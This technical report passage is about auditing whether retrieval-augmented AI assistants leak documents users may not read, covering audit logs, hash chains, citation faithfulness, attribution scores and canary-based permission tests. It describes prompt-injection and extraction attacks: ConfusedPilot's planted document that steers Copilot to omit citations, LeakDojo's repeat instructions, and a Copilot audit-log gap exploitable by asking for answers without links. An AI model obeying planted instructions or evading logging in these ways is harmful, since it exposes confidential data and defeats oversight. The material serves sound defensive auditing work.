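| Permission decision | Whether the action succeeded, with details of the policy if one blocked or restricted access |
| Model and version | Present |
| Answer identifier | Present |

An auditor can use these records to replay access checks on whole files. Each record gives the user, the time and the file, but the auditor has to get the file's past permissions and the user's past groups from elsewhere. Where every passage in a file has the same permissions as the file, the missing passage identifiers don't affect the verdict. However, an auditor who finds a file the user wasn't allowed to read can't tell whether the model received its title page or its salary table. Without versions,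 the auditor will also find it hard to establish what the file contained at the time.

It is also unclear which of the four lists the record represents. Microsoft describes it as the resources that Copilot "accessed" in response to the request, which could include files that Copilot opened but never passed to the model. If a denied file appears in the record, an auditor therefore needs to investigate before concluding that the model received it. The sensitivity label is useful because it would let an auditor look for confidential emails that Copilot should not have accessed.

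Microsoft closed a gap in its Copilot audit records in 2025, and Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) then confirmed in a test that the record listed the files Copilot had reviewed. Separate interaction records hold the text of prompts and answers, and compliance staff can retrieve them. According to a Microsoft notice, administrators can also have Purview store prompts and responses from applications that companies build on Microsoft's Foundry platform, with the worldwide rollout starting in May 2026.

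### What a hash chain or signature proves

A replay is only as good as the records it uses, and someone responsible for a leak might want to change them. Tamper-evident logs make such changes detectable. Most rely on a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a piece of data and that changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

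$$h_i=H(r_i\,\Vert\,h_{i-1})$$

Here r is the content of record i, H is the hash function and the double bar means joining the two pieces of data. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype in which a checking program recomputes the whole chain and reports the first mismatch. If an administrator deletes the record of the analyst's 10:00 question, the next record no longer matches.

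The administrator could also recompute every later hash, so that the altered chain passes the check. *AuditWeave* (2026), a software library for audit evidence, acknowledges this weakness. The usual defence is to regularly send the latest hash to a party outside the administrator's control, such as a timestamping service. A rewritten chain would then not match the hash held there.

Le Ray (2025), in *Policy-Governed RAG*, proposes a signed receipt for each important answer. The proposal is a design study with no deployment or user tests, and its performance figures are targets. The design starts with a manifest, a list of approved documents with a hash of each document's version. Software hashes the entries, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, called the Merkle root, remains. The operator publishes the root with a timestamp. An auditor can later confirm, without downloading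 the whole list, that a document version was in the manifest. For an ordinary tree of 65,536 documents, roughly the largest size Le Ray recommends, the proof needs only 16 hashes.

The receipt then combines a hash of the answer, the versions of the rules in force, the results of the checks and the proofs for the cited passages. The operator signs the receipt with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature offline. If someone steals the secret key, the operator must revoke it and review every receipt signed with it during the affected period. If the underlying evidence is intact, the operator can sign the receipt again.

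A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly this content and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content was true. Le Ray describes the receipts as evidence of process, not of truth.

The minimum fields in Le Ray's receipts include checks on licence, jurisdiction and date, but not the user or a decision about her access. The receipts also cover only the cited passages and the smallest set of evidence that still supports the answer, whereas a permission audit needs everything the model received. If the bonus memo was in the context but the answer didn't cite it, the receipt could pass verification without listing the memo. An organisation that adopted this design would need to add the user, the permission decisions and the full list of passages in the context.

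In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested what a hash chain protects in the logs of coding agents. The software that controls these agents also writes the log of each run. The researchers added a hash chain to one such program and made it write false logs. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. The chain verified in all 28 runs, because nobody had changed the logs after the program wrote them.

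A second log, kept outside the program, was much more useful. Dai and colleagues separately recorded the traffic between the program and the model, then compared that record with the program's own log. On one set of runs, for which they had fixed the rules in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 altered logs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. It also showed that SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, had left some of the model's tool calls out of its own logs in 19 of 28 runs, a fault that nobody had planted.

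Coding agents differ from document assistants, but the same arrangement should work for both. A different team could run a gateway that handles every call to the model and keeps hashes of the passages sent through it. The auditor could then compare these with hashes of the passages in the source record. This would catch an application that gave the model six passages but recorded five.

An auditor can also receive an incomplete set of genuine records. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a proposal for signed receipts, gives the example of a log operator who returns ten receipts when twenty exist. Each of the ten passes every cryptographic check. The auditor can instead download the full log and search it directly, which takes more resources but doesn't rely on the operator's search.

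### The log as a sensitive collection

A full source record can expose more confidential information than the leak it was meant to detect. It might show that the analyst asked about parental leave, a medical condition or how to complain about her manager. If the log stores the text of each passage, it also becomes a second copy of the company's confidential documents, and an engineer who isn't allowed to read the bonus memo could find it there. Even file names, which Copilot's audit records include, can reveal a planned merger or redundancies.

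Replay uses the identifiers of the user and the documents, the time and the permission history, and needs none of this text. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend storing hashes instead of content by default and keeping content only in certain cases, such as when the system refused a request or sent it for human review. They would also delete content sooner than the rest of the record. An auditor needs the identifiers and the permission history for as long as replay might be necessary, because verdicts become "unknown" if either is lost.

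Hashing alone gives weak protection to short or predictable text. Anyone who obtains the hash of a salary figure can hash every plausible figure and look for a match. Mixing a random value into each hash prevents this, as long as that value stays secret. *Mandato* (2026), a system for controlling what AI agents may do, likewise replaces sensitive values with hash-based commitments, so the operator can reveal a particular value later without storing large amounts of personal data in the log.

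Changing an entry normally breaks a hash chain, but the design in *aiAuthZ* (2026), an authorization system for AI agents, lets an operator delete old content and still verify the chain. The system encrypts the sensitive contents. When the retention period ends, the operator clears the encrypted contents but leaves the entries in place.

The logs need their own access rules. Under Darapaneni and colleagues' scheme, employees can read the records of their own requests, engineers see only performance data and auditors see everything, while another log tracks who has read each record. Replacing names with pseudonyms does not fully protect users, because people often identify themselves in what they type, as in a prompt that begins "As the only paediatric nurse on the night shift". Microsoft (2026) announced that analysts using Purview's tool for investigating insider risks would be able to view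 the prompts and responses linked to an alert even when the tool hides users' names.

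## Do an answer's citations show what the system read?

Most users never see a source record, only citations, which are small numbers or links beside the sentences of an answer. A model or a matching program adds these citations, and they can omit a document that the model received or point to one that had no effect on the answer. When the assistant tells the junior analyst the size of the bonus budget and links to a document, she will probably assume that the figure came from that document, which is often but not always true.

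### Correct citations and faithful ones

Suppose two of the five passages in the analyst's context give the total bonus budget as $4 million. One comes from a budget summary that she is allowed to read, and the other comes from the executive bonus memo, which a faulty filter let through. The answer gives the figure and cites the summary. This citation is correct because the summary supports the claim, but it is faithful only if the model used the summary to produce the figure.

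Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, set three conditions for a faithful citation: the document was in the context, it supports the statement, and it had a causal effect on the statement. A citation can meet the first two conditions but fail the third if the model answers from what it learned in training and then attaches a passage that happens to agree, which they call post-rationalization. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany might answer "Berlin" from training and cite a passage that gives Berlin as the capital, and the output would look the same as if the model had used the passage.

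Automatic checks usually test only correctness, with a second model judging whether the cited passage implies the claim. In the bonus example, that model would approve the citation of the summary, and so would the analyst if she opened the summary and found the $4 million there. This is enough to confirm a figure, but it doesn't show an auditor whether the system read the memo.

### Where citations come from

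The simplest method is to number the passages in the context and instruct the model to cite a passage number after each sentence. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (2026) lists several weaknesses. The model may not follow the instruction. It may overlook a source in the middle of a long context. And if the format allows only one source per sentence, the model can't cite every source for a sentence that combines several.

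Other systems add citations after the answer is written, by searching for documents that match its text. Wallat and colleagues describe these citations as unfaithful by design, because the matching ignores how the model produced the answer. If this search is separate from the one that supplied the context, a citation may point to a document the model never received. The later search needs its own permission check. Without one, the analyst could see a link to the bonus memo even when the model's context contained nothing forbidden.

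Text inside a document can also affect whether the model cites it. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) showed this in *ConfusedPilot* with the version of Microsoft 365 Copilot then in use. In their invented company, a saleswoman shares a false sales report containing instructions for the AI system. When an executive asks about sales, Copilot answers from the false report without linking to it. The attack requires no access beyond the ability to share a document. The executive was allowed to read the report, so access control did not fail in this case. But the same kind of text in a document the user is not allowed to read could also keep that document out of the citations.

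### How easily a citation moves

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization by planting text. They used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG, and real user questions answerable from Wikipedia. The model received five passages per question and answered with citations. The researchers then copied a short cited statement from the answer, typically two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another passage and asked the question again. The copied words carry almost no information on their own, so a model that cites passages for their content should not cite the altered passage.

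The new answer repeated the old statement in 63–70% of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered passage 12% of the time when that passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but the first answer had not cited it, and 55% when the first answer had cited it for something else.

These figures lack a baseline, because the researchers did not measure how often the model would have cited the same passages without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, add one and subtract it:

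$$\text{Attr}=P(\text{cite}\mid\text{planted})-P(\text{cite}\mid\text{not planted})$$

The researchers used a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took four consecutive words from one sentence of its answer and planted them in a retrieved passage that the sentence had not cited. The baseline for these passages is zero almost by definition, because removing the planted words restores the original context, and the model, run without randomness, repeats its original answer.

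| Question set | Source of passages | Citations that moved to the altered passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 2.9% |

In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead, even though the article was still in the context.

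The baseline matters most for passages that the answer already cites for another sentence. Counting a citation of the altered passage anywhere in the answer gives a raw rate of 79–90%, but the rate without the planted words is 100%, because the experiment selected passages that the answer already cited. Counting only citations attached to the right sentence gives an effect of 11–20 percentage points. Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage without this control, so it deserves less weight than their other figures. Their 57% is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a different model and citation format and leaves out answers that did not repeat the statement. Any of these differences could explain part of the gap between 57% and 14%.

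Khan and Bhuyan interpret their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia questions. I would be more cautious about that interpretation, for a reason their limitations section gives. After the planting, the altered passage does contain the words, so a model that cites it may simply be following the instruction to cite the passages.

They did not check by hand how often this happened. The explanation is weak in the Ledger case because the pasted fragment doesn't name the film or finish the claim. Still, the rates measure how easily matching words can move a citation, and the share of unfaithful citations in unaltered contexts could be higher or lower.

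Training a model to give correct answers does not appear to help. Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents, all built from the same Qwen model and trained with rewards for correct final answers. The agents' rates ranged from 1.6 percentage points lower than the original model's to 4.3 points higher. The only statistically significant difference was an increase from 2.9% to 5.9% on web pages for the agent R-Search. The test would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, but it gave the agents fixed passages, so it didn't measure how they cite when they run their own searches.

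van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside another small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, and copied internal values from one run into the other to see which of them changed the model's tendency to cite. For the question "What is the capital of Uganda?", the values at the word "Uganda" had a large effect. Copying them across could restore or break the citation, although the question's wording was identical in both runs. The values at the answer itself were not among the most decisive. This suggests that the model cites partly because a name in the question also appears in the document, through a process somewhat separate from the one that produces the answer.

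Consistent with that explanation, strengthening the components involved by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely affected whether the answers were correct. The main analysis covers short questions about single facts. On 6,808 harder questions that required several documents, the unmodified model cited exactly the right set only 0.1% of the time, although some citations in the wrong format probably went uncounted. None of these experiments used a current frontier model, so their rates may not apply to one.

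### Removing a source and measuring the change

Engineers can also estimate how much a source influenced an answer without relying on citations. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) named this problem context attribution, which means finding the parts of the context that led a model to generate a particular statement. Many methods start by removing sources and measuring how much less probable the original answer becomes.

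Let C be the set of n documents in the context, q the question and a the original answer, made up of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on. For any subset S of the documents, Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define its value as the log-probability of the original answer given only those documents:

$$v(S)=\log P(a\mid q,S)=\sum_t \log P(a_t\mid a_{<t},q,S)$$

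The removal score of document j, also called its leave-one-out score, is the drop in value when j alone is missing:

$$r_j=v(C)-v(C\setminus\{j\})$$

This means running the model n + 1 times, once with the full context and once with each document removed. Its weakness is that it tests each document only when all the others are present.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this by considering every combination. Imagine adding the documents to an empty context one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the value rises when document j arrives. The Shapley value is the average rise over all possible orders:

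$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq C\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\big]$$

An exact calculation for n documents requires evaluating all 2ⁿ subsets, which is 32 for five documents, 1,024 for ten and over a million for twenty. Kernel SHAP and ContextCite evaluate only a sample of subsets and fit a linear model with one weight per document.

Nematov and colleagues compared the methods on 100 questions from Natural Questions, with ten documents per question, using three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each k from two to five, they used exhaustive search to find the k documents whose joint removal lowered the value most. They then calculated what share of those documents appeared among each method's k highest-scoring documents.

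| Method | Evaluations for ten documents | Share found, across models and values of k |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | 11 | 0.52–0.62 |
| Kernel SHAP, 32 samples | 32 | 0.67–0.75 |
| Kernel SHAP, 100 samples | 100 | 0.71–0.79 |
| ContextCite, 100 samples | 100 | 0.73–0.82 |
| Exact Shapley | 1,024 | 0.70–0.80 |

A random choice would find k/10 of the most influential group on average. When k is five, that is 0.5, and removal did only slightly better at 0.59–0.61. Estimating Shapley values from a hundred sampled subsets worked about as well as calculating them exactly, but even the exact values missed 20–30% of the group.

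*MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025) proposes a method that needs less computation, intended for paying publishers whose pages contribute to AI search answers. A judge model divides the answer into key points and scores how well each source supports each point. The value of a set of sources is the weighted sum of its best score for each point. This function is simple enough that a program can calculate its exact Shapley values by sorting the scores. On MuSiQUE, a set of multi-step questions, the method's top sources overlapped closely with those that human annotators had marked as relevant (0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1). The method used 5.4% of the tokens that full Shapley values required.

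However, the method measures how well each source supports the answer without rerunning the model that wrote it, so it would also credit a supporting source that the model had ignored. That may be acceptable when the goal is to pay publishers, but for an auditor the method has the same limitation as checking whether a citation is correct.

Another group of methods examines the model's internal state while it generates the answer. Some track attention weights, which control how strongly each part of the input feeds into the next token. Others use gradients, which measure how much a small change to the input would alter the output. Qi and colleagues developed an early method of this kind for RAG in 2024. These methods need access to the model's internals, and companies that use a model through an outside provider usually don't have it. Nematov and colleagues note that researchers still disagree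 about whether attention weights reliably show what caused an output.

### When two documents contain the same figure

The bonus example shows why an auditor can't use influence scores in place of a list of the context. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the value be 1 if the model can give the $4 million figure from the documents available and 0 if it can't. Call the permitted summary P and the forbidden memo F, and ignore the other three passages. Either document is enough:

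$$v(\varnothing)=0,\qquad v(\{P\})=v(\{F\})=v(\{P,F\})=1$$

Removing the memo leaves the summary, so the value stays at 1 and the memo's removal score is 1 − 1 = 0. The summary's score is also 0. Taken literally, these scores mean that neither document contributed to the answer, even though the model needed at least one of them to give it.

For the Shapley values there are two possible orders. If the summary comes first, it raises the value from 0 to 1 and the memo adds nothing. If the memo comes first, it gets all the credit. The average is the same for both:

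$$\phi_P=\phi_F=\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(0)=\tfrac12$$

| | Permitted summary | Forbidden memo |
|---|---|---|
| Removal score | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ | ½ |
| Log of the context | Listed | Listed |

Shapley values do better here, but the memo's score depends on what else the search found, while the log would list the memo regardless. If ten documents in the context contained the figure, each would get only a tenth of the credit. If the model could give the figure with no documents at all, perhaps because the analyst had typed it in her question, both documents would score zero.

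Real scores are also less even than the arithmetic suggests. When Nematov and colleagues gave a model two near-duplicate documents, whichever came first consistently scored higher. They found a different bias when an answer required two linked facts. In one example, one document named the most popular actor on an invented planet and another gave that actor's salary. The model needed both documents to say what the most popular actor earned, but every method gave most of the credit to the one with the salary. An auditor relying on these scores could easily underestimate the role of a forbidden document that identified the person.

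### The gap in Copilot's audit log

An audit log, like citations, can omit files that the system read, as a 2025 fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot showed. Zack Korman, who works at the security-training company Pistachio, describes the fault in the company's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*. On 4 July 2025 Korman was testing a product that uses Microsoft's audit log and noticed that the log sometimes didn't show that Copilot had accessed a file it summarised. Further tests showed that the access was missing when the user had asked for an answer without a link to the file. A departing employee could therefore have used Copilot to go through company documents without leaving the usual trace. The access could also go unlogged by accident, which is how Korman found the fault.

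The fault did not let users reach files they had no permission to open. But a replay can check only the files in the record, so the same gap would have hidden a forbidden file if another fault had let one through.

Korman reported the problem to Microsoft at once. According to Korman, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same fault a year earlier and Microsoft had not fixed it. Bargury spoke at the Black Hat security conference in August 2024, and Dark Reading's *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers* reported his warning that attackers could use Copilot to extract data without producing logs.

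Korman's account is also the main source for how Microsoft handled the report. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, but Microsoft's tracking page still listed the fault as one its staff were trying to reproduce. On 2 August Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on 17 August, and Petri's *Microsoft Fixes Critical Copilot Flaw Allowing Audit Log Evasion* gives the same date. Microsoft declined to issue a CVE number, the public identifier that security teams use to track a vulnerability. It first said this was because customers did not need to take any action, and then because it had rated the fault "important" rather than "critical".

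On 14 August Microsoft told Korman that it had no plans to notify customers. Korman objected that organisations which rely on the log for legal compliance needed to know that their records from before 18 August might be incomplete. The objection is fair, because fixing the software does not restore the missing entries, and an auditor who didn't know about the fault would treat the old records as complete.

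After Korman's article appeared, Office 365 for IT Pros tested the fix by asking Copilot to summarise a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The record did list the files, so the fix worked in that case, but one test can't show that it covers every way Copilot can reach a file.

Accounts differ on what was missing from the audit log. Korman writes that the log was empty, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Enables Undetectable Access to Sensitive Files* (2025), an incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, refers to access without audit log records. According to Office 365 for IT Pros, Copilot's audit event existed but did not capture the file's name. The difference affects how an auditor can investigate past access. If the events exist without file names, the auditor can at least list the Copilot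 requests that show no file and investigate them. If there were no events, the auditor would have to find the requests in another source, such as the stored text of prompts and answers.

Microsoft has not published a cause. The pattern suggests, but does not prove, that Copilot built its list of accessed files from the links displayed in the answer rather than from what it had retrieved. When asked for an answer without a link, Copilot may instead have obtained the text from another source, such as a search index, that Microsoft's software did not log. Either way, the wording of a request changed the record of what the system had accessed.

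Audit logs can also fail again after a repair. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a separate fault in Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. In August and September 2025, the tool failed to log certain administrative changes, such as changes to how an agent was shared. Microsoft had restored the logging by 5 October, but two of the four affected event types later became unreliable again and still were in March 2026. A company that depends on such a log should therefore repeat its tests after the supplier announces a fix.

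### Using citations and records together

Citations are still useful because they let ordinary users notice an odd source. If the analyst sees "Executive bonus memo" under an answer, she can report it the same day, while an auditor might not review the answer for months. When the application numbers the passages and the model cites one of those numbers, the citation is good evidence that the passage was in the context, though a passage can be in the context without being cited.

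An audit should therefore use a record that the application writes when it assembles the context, before the model generates any text. The application should build the record from the same data it sends to the model. Then a request to leave out links, an instruction hidden in a document or poor citation by the model can't remove an entry.

Once a replay has found a forbidden passage, influence scores can help investigators decide which cases to examine first. In the earlier example of 10,000 answers with five passages each, computing exact Shapley values for every answer would take 320,000 evaluations. The 12 flagged passages come from at most 12 answers, which would take no more than 384. Scoring requires the original text of the passages and sends the forbidden ones through a model again, so it should run under the same access rules as the log. A high score suggests that the passage shaped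 the answer, but a low score is not enough to close the case, because another document in the context may have contained the same figure.

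## How is an adversarial test of a sensitive repository built?

Replay works on past answers, whereas probes can test a repository before any real user asks about it. The method has seven steps:

1. Choose the repositories that would do the most harm if they leaked.
2. Write down which roles should and should not be able to read each one.
3. Create a test account for each role.
4. Plant canary documents, which are harmless invented documents with a unique fact, in each repository.
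5. Send probes about those facts from every account.
6. Inspect both the context and the answer for each probe.
7. Remove the canaries and confirm that they are gone.

### Repositories, roles and accounts

Harm is a better guide than size. Forty documents about a planned merger may deserve more probes than a wiki of forty thousand pages.

The expected permissions should come from the repository's owner. If the tester copies them from the ACLs, the test can only show whether the system applies those ACLs. Comparing the owner's reply with the ACLs will also reveal some oversharing before anyone sends a query.

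Suppose the company picks four repositories and six roles:

| Repository | Junior analyst | Sales manager | Engineer | HR officer | Company lawyer | Chief financial officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow | Deny | Allow |
| Merger plans | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow | Allow |
| Staff complaints | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow | Deny | Deny |
| Legal disputes | Deny | Deny | Deny | Deny | Allow | Deny |

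This makes 24 pairs of a role and a repository. The system should allow 6 of them and deny 18.

Each test account should be an ordinary account in the staff directory, with the same group memberships as a real employee in the role it represents, and the tester should sign in the way staff do. An administrator's "view as this user" function may run different code and skip the filter the tester wants to check.

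### Writing a canary

The tester might plant a memo in the executive pay folder, stating that the Larkfield retention scheme pays 37 managers $14,620 each. There is no such scheme. If the answer the analyst receives includes $14,620, the memo has leaked, but she has learned nothing true about anyone's pay.

An invented secret, such as a made-up salary, is safer to test with than a real one and gives a result that is easier to interpret. A successful probe for a real secret would put it on the tester's screen, in the test logs and possibly on a model provider's servers. A model might also have learned a real figure in training, because listed companies publish some executives' pay, or a second document in the collection might contain it. The model can't have learned an invented figure in training, and the tester can search the collection beforehand to make sure that no other document contains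 it.

The canary should otherwise look like its neighbours, so that the ingestion program and the search treat it the same way. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a method for checking whether an AI provider trains on its customers' retrieved documents, uses realistic documents and queries written so that each document is a natural match. *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game* (2026) uses meaningless strings that don't occur in ordinary text, which works because the system adds them to passages the search has already found. In a permission test, the search has to find the canary by its meaning, so a fact in a normal sentence is better.

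Canaries should also stay off the lists that output filters use. Gwerder's (2026) bachelor thesis, *Automated Red-Teaming Framework for RAG Systems*, tested an assistant for an invented company. Masking the output reliably hid the secrets registered with the filter, but an unregistered control secret often remained visible. A test with only registered canaries would have made the filter look much better than it was.

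The five canaries in a repository can each get their permissions in a different way. One file might have its own ACL, another might inherit one from its folder, and a third might rely on a group inside another group. An ingestion program is likely to make mistakes in handling these differences. However, the current version of the program labels new canaries, so they won't reveal passages that an older version left unlabeled. To find those, someone still has to compare the index's labels with the ACLs.

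### Positive controls

Five canaries in each of four repositories make 20 documents. With four wordings for each canary, there are 80 different queries, and each of the six accounts sends all of them:

$$18\times5\times4=360\ \text{denied probes},\qquad 6\times5\times4=120\ \text{positive controls}$$

A positive control is the same probe sent from an account that is allowed to read the document. Suppose the ingestion program skipped the Larkfield memo because it couldn't read the file format. The analyst's probe finds nothing, as it would if the filter were working. But the chief financial officer's probe also finds nothing, so the tester knows that the analyst's result is little evidence that the filter works.

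In the test of the staff complaints repository, the HR officer's account is the only experimental control. If one of its 20 queries fails to find its canary, the tester can learn almost nothing from the same query sent from the other five accounts. The tester should then fix the canary or the query's wording and send the query again from all six accounts.

Three of the accounts are not allowed to read any of the four repositories. If a mistake in the analyst's account stopped it from retrieving anything, the account would still pass all 80 of its probes. The tester can catch this by planting one more canary in the staff handbook, which every account is allowed to read.

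Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Mind the Hook*, planted invented email addresses in a collection, one per document, and sent queries designed to extract them. The answers revealed 53 of 150 addresses with no defence, and none with a defence that replaces names and addresses. Because the same queries extracted addresses in the undefended run, the zero is evidence that the defence works. That evidence is limited, because the queries failed to extract the other 97 addresses even without a defence.

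Li and colleagues also found that three other defences in their benchmark, all of which they had written themselves, never altered the text of an answer. In each defence, the code that should have changed the answer was a placeholder that returned the text unchanged. They recommend reading the code to see which part of the system a defence acts on before interpreting its score.

In Liu's work on assistants with memory, no forbidden item reached the context on 2,549 questions from existing conversation datasets. The same was true with unrestricted retrieval, because the datasets contain no competing facts that belong to different audiences. Liu acknowledges that this test could show whether the system still found permitted items, but not that it kept forbidden ones out.

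### Inspecting the context and the answer

A denied probe fails if the canary reaches the context, even if the answer doesn't mention it. A tester who reads only the answers would miss this, so the tester should get the context from the source record or, better, from a gateway that logs every call to the model. The tester should check both the context and the answer for the controls too. If the chief financial officer's context contains the memo but the model declines to give the figure, the analyst's probe can still show whether the filter kept the memo out of the context, but it provides little evidence about what the answer might reveal.

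The tester has to check the answer for the fact in any form. A search for "14,620" would miss the fact if the model said that the Larkfield scheme costs $540,940 in total, which is 37 times $14,620. In an experiment in *Protection Is Not One Event*, a guard against copied wording reduced copying of 20-token stretches to 0.0%, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting them to earlier answers, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from a system using the small model Qwen3-8B. A second model can judge whether an answer reveals the fact. Gwerder found that exact matching and judging by a model make different errors, and recommends human review for ambiguous or serious cases.

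### Questions and added instructions

The four wordings in the example combine two questions with the presence or absence of an added instruction:

| | No instruction | With an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question about the canary's subject | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
| Paraphrase that avoids the document's own terms | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |

The instruction is meant to make the model repeat what it has received. The tester uses the same instruction for both questions, so that any difference in the results comes from the question.

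Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, show why the two parts should vary separately. They ran six published extraction attacks against RAG systems in which the whole collection counted as secret. They divided each attack into a query, which determines what the search finds, and an instruction, which tries to make the model repeat it. Coverage is the number of different passages the search found, as a share of the most it could have found in 200 queries. The trigger rate is the share of queries that made the model repeat a large part of a retrieved passage. Multiplying the two gives a close estimate of leakage, the number of different passages that leaked as a share of the same maximum:

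$$\text{leakage}\approx\text{coverage}\times\text{trigger rate}$$

| Attack, model and collection | Coverage | Trigger rate | Product | Measured leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed queries, Gemini 3 Flash, Enron emails | 87.4% | 88.5% | 77.3% | 72.3% |
| Fixed queries, Qwen3-235B, Enron emails | 87.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Adaptive queries, GPT-5.1, scientific papers | 7.0% | 100% | 7.0% | 7.0% |

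The first two rows come from the same attack. The search supplied nearly the same share of passages to both models, but Qwen3-235B almost never repeated them. If those passages had been forbidden, both systems would have had an equally serious permission fault, but a tester reading only the answers would have almost entirely missed it in the Qwen3-235B system. In the third row, the instruction always worked, but the queries kept finding the same few passages.

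A permission filter mainly affects coverage, because it should keep forbidden passages from reaching the model regardless of the instruction. A canary in the context after wording 1 is therefore enough to prove a fault in the filter, and wording 2 tests whether an instruction makes the model reveal more. The instruction is also part of the search query, so it can change which passages the search finds. Comparing the contexts for wordings 1 and 2 would show any such change.

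Zhang and colleagues also found that models that follow instructions better tend to leak more (a correlation of 0.58). A company that upgrades its model should therefore repeat the probes that contain instructions, even if nothing else has changed.

### Probes that need more than one step

Some faults appear only in a sequence of actions, which the 480 queries don't include.

- **Questions spanning repositories.** The sales manager asks how a customer's contract relates to a pending legal dispute. The manager may read the contract but not the dispute file. This tests whether a knowledge graph leads the search from a permitted passage to a forbidden one.
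- **Follow-up turns.** The analyst starts with an innocent question about bonuses and then asks for more detail or for the full document. This tests whether the system rechecks text from earlier turns, a weakness that Arceo and Narsing also list. The tester should start every other probe in a new conversation, so that earlier text can't affect the result.
- **Recently revoked access.** The tester gives an account access to a canary, confirms that it can find it, removes the access, and repeats the question every few minutes. The same account serves as its own positive control, and the last successful probe gives a minimum for the delay.
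- **Repeated questions.** The chief financial officer's account asks a question, and the analyst's account immediately asks the same one. This tests whether the system shares cached answers between users.
- **Direct calls.** The tester sends the query to the search interface without using the chat page. Arceo and Narsing include modified clients that do this among the attackers a system should withstand.

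Several people can also pool what they learn from separate accounts. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (Burnat, 2026) analyses this for services that add random noise to their relevance scores, so that one account's results reveal little about whether a particular document is in the index. This protection is known as differential privacy. The parameter ε describes its strength, and a smaller ε means stronger protection.

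Suppose k accounts each send the same query n times, and the noise in each score has standard deviation σ. The average of all the scores has a standard deviation of only

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{kn}}$$

If the document's presence changes the true score by Δ, that change is Δ√(kn)/σ standard deviations of the average. The signal therefore grows with the square root of the number of accounts, and so does the combined privacy loss:

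$$\varepsilon_k\approx\sqrt{k}\,\varepsilon_{\text{account}}$$

A service that guarantees ε = 1 against each account provides about ε = 3.16 against ten accounts working together and ε = 7.07 against fifty. Burnat confirmed the trend in simulations. With ε = 4 per account, the chance of correctly telling whether an index contained the document rose from 53.1% with one account to 63.8% with twenty, compared with 50% for guessing.

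These accounts must all be able to search the same index. Burnat notes that if access control works, accounts from another tenant learn nothing about the index. In a test on a million passages, the results visible to users were also close to chance, and the trend was clear only in internal scores hidden from users.

Pooling answers from several accounts is a smaller concern for most document assistants, because they use a plain permission filter and add no noise that pooling could average away. It still matters if a faulty system leaks fragments. One denied account might learn that the Larkfield scheme covers 37 managers and another that it costs $540,940, which together give the payment to each manager. The tester can check for this by scoring the answers from several denied accounts as one answer.

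### Running the same query with and without the document

A search for the canary's fact can miss subtler effects of a forbidden document. Suppose the system retrieves five passages, including the Larkfield memo, and a filter applied after retrieval removes the memo, leaving the analyst with four. If the memo had not been in the index, another permitted passage would have taken its place. The ordinary probe passes because no text from the memo got through, but the memo has still changed what the analyst receives.

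A paired test detects this by running the same query on two copies of the index that differ only in the forbidden document. Let R(u,q,D) be the context that the system builds for user u, query q and collection D, and let x be a document that u may not read. The system passes if

$$R(u,q,D)=R(u,q,D\setminus\{x\})$$

Under this strict standard, any difference that x causes is a leak, whether or not the tester expected it, so the tester doesn't need a list of secrets to search for.

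Liu's memory experiment works much like a paired test. For one type of question, Liu added up to eight similar facts about other people that the system was not allowed to use. With permissions applied before ranking, both of Liu's systems retrieved the same 20 candidates and built the same context in all 10,000 histories, however many facts Liu added. With unrestricted retrieval, this never happened, and the share of relevant permitted items that appeared in the top five fell from 0.974 to 0.616.

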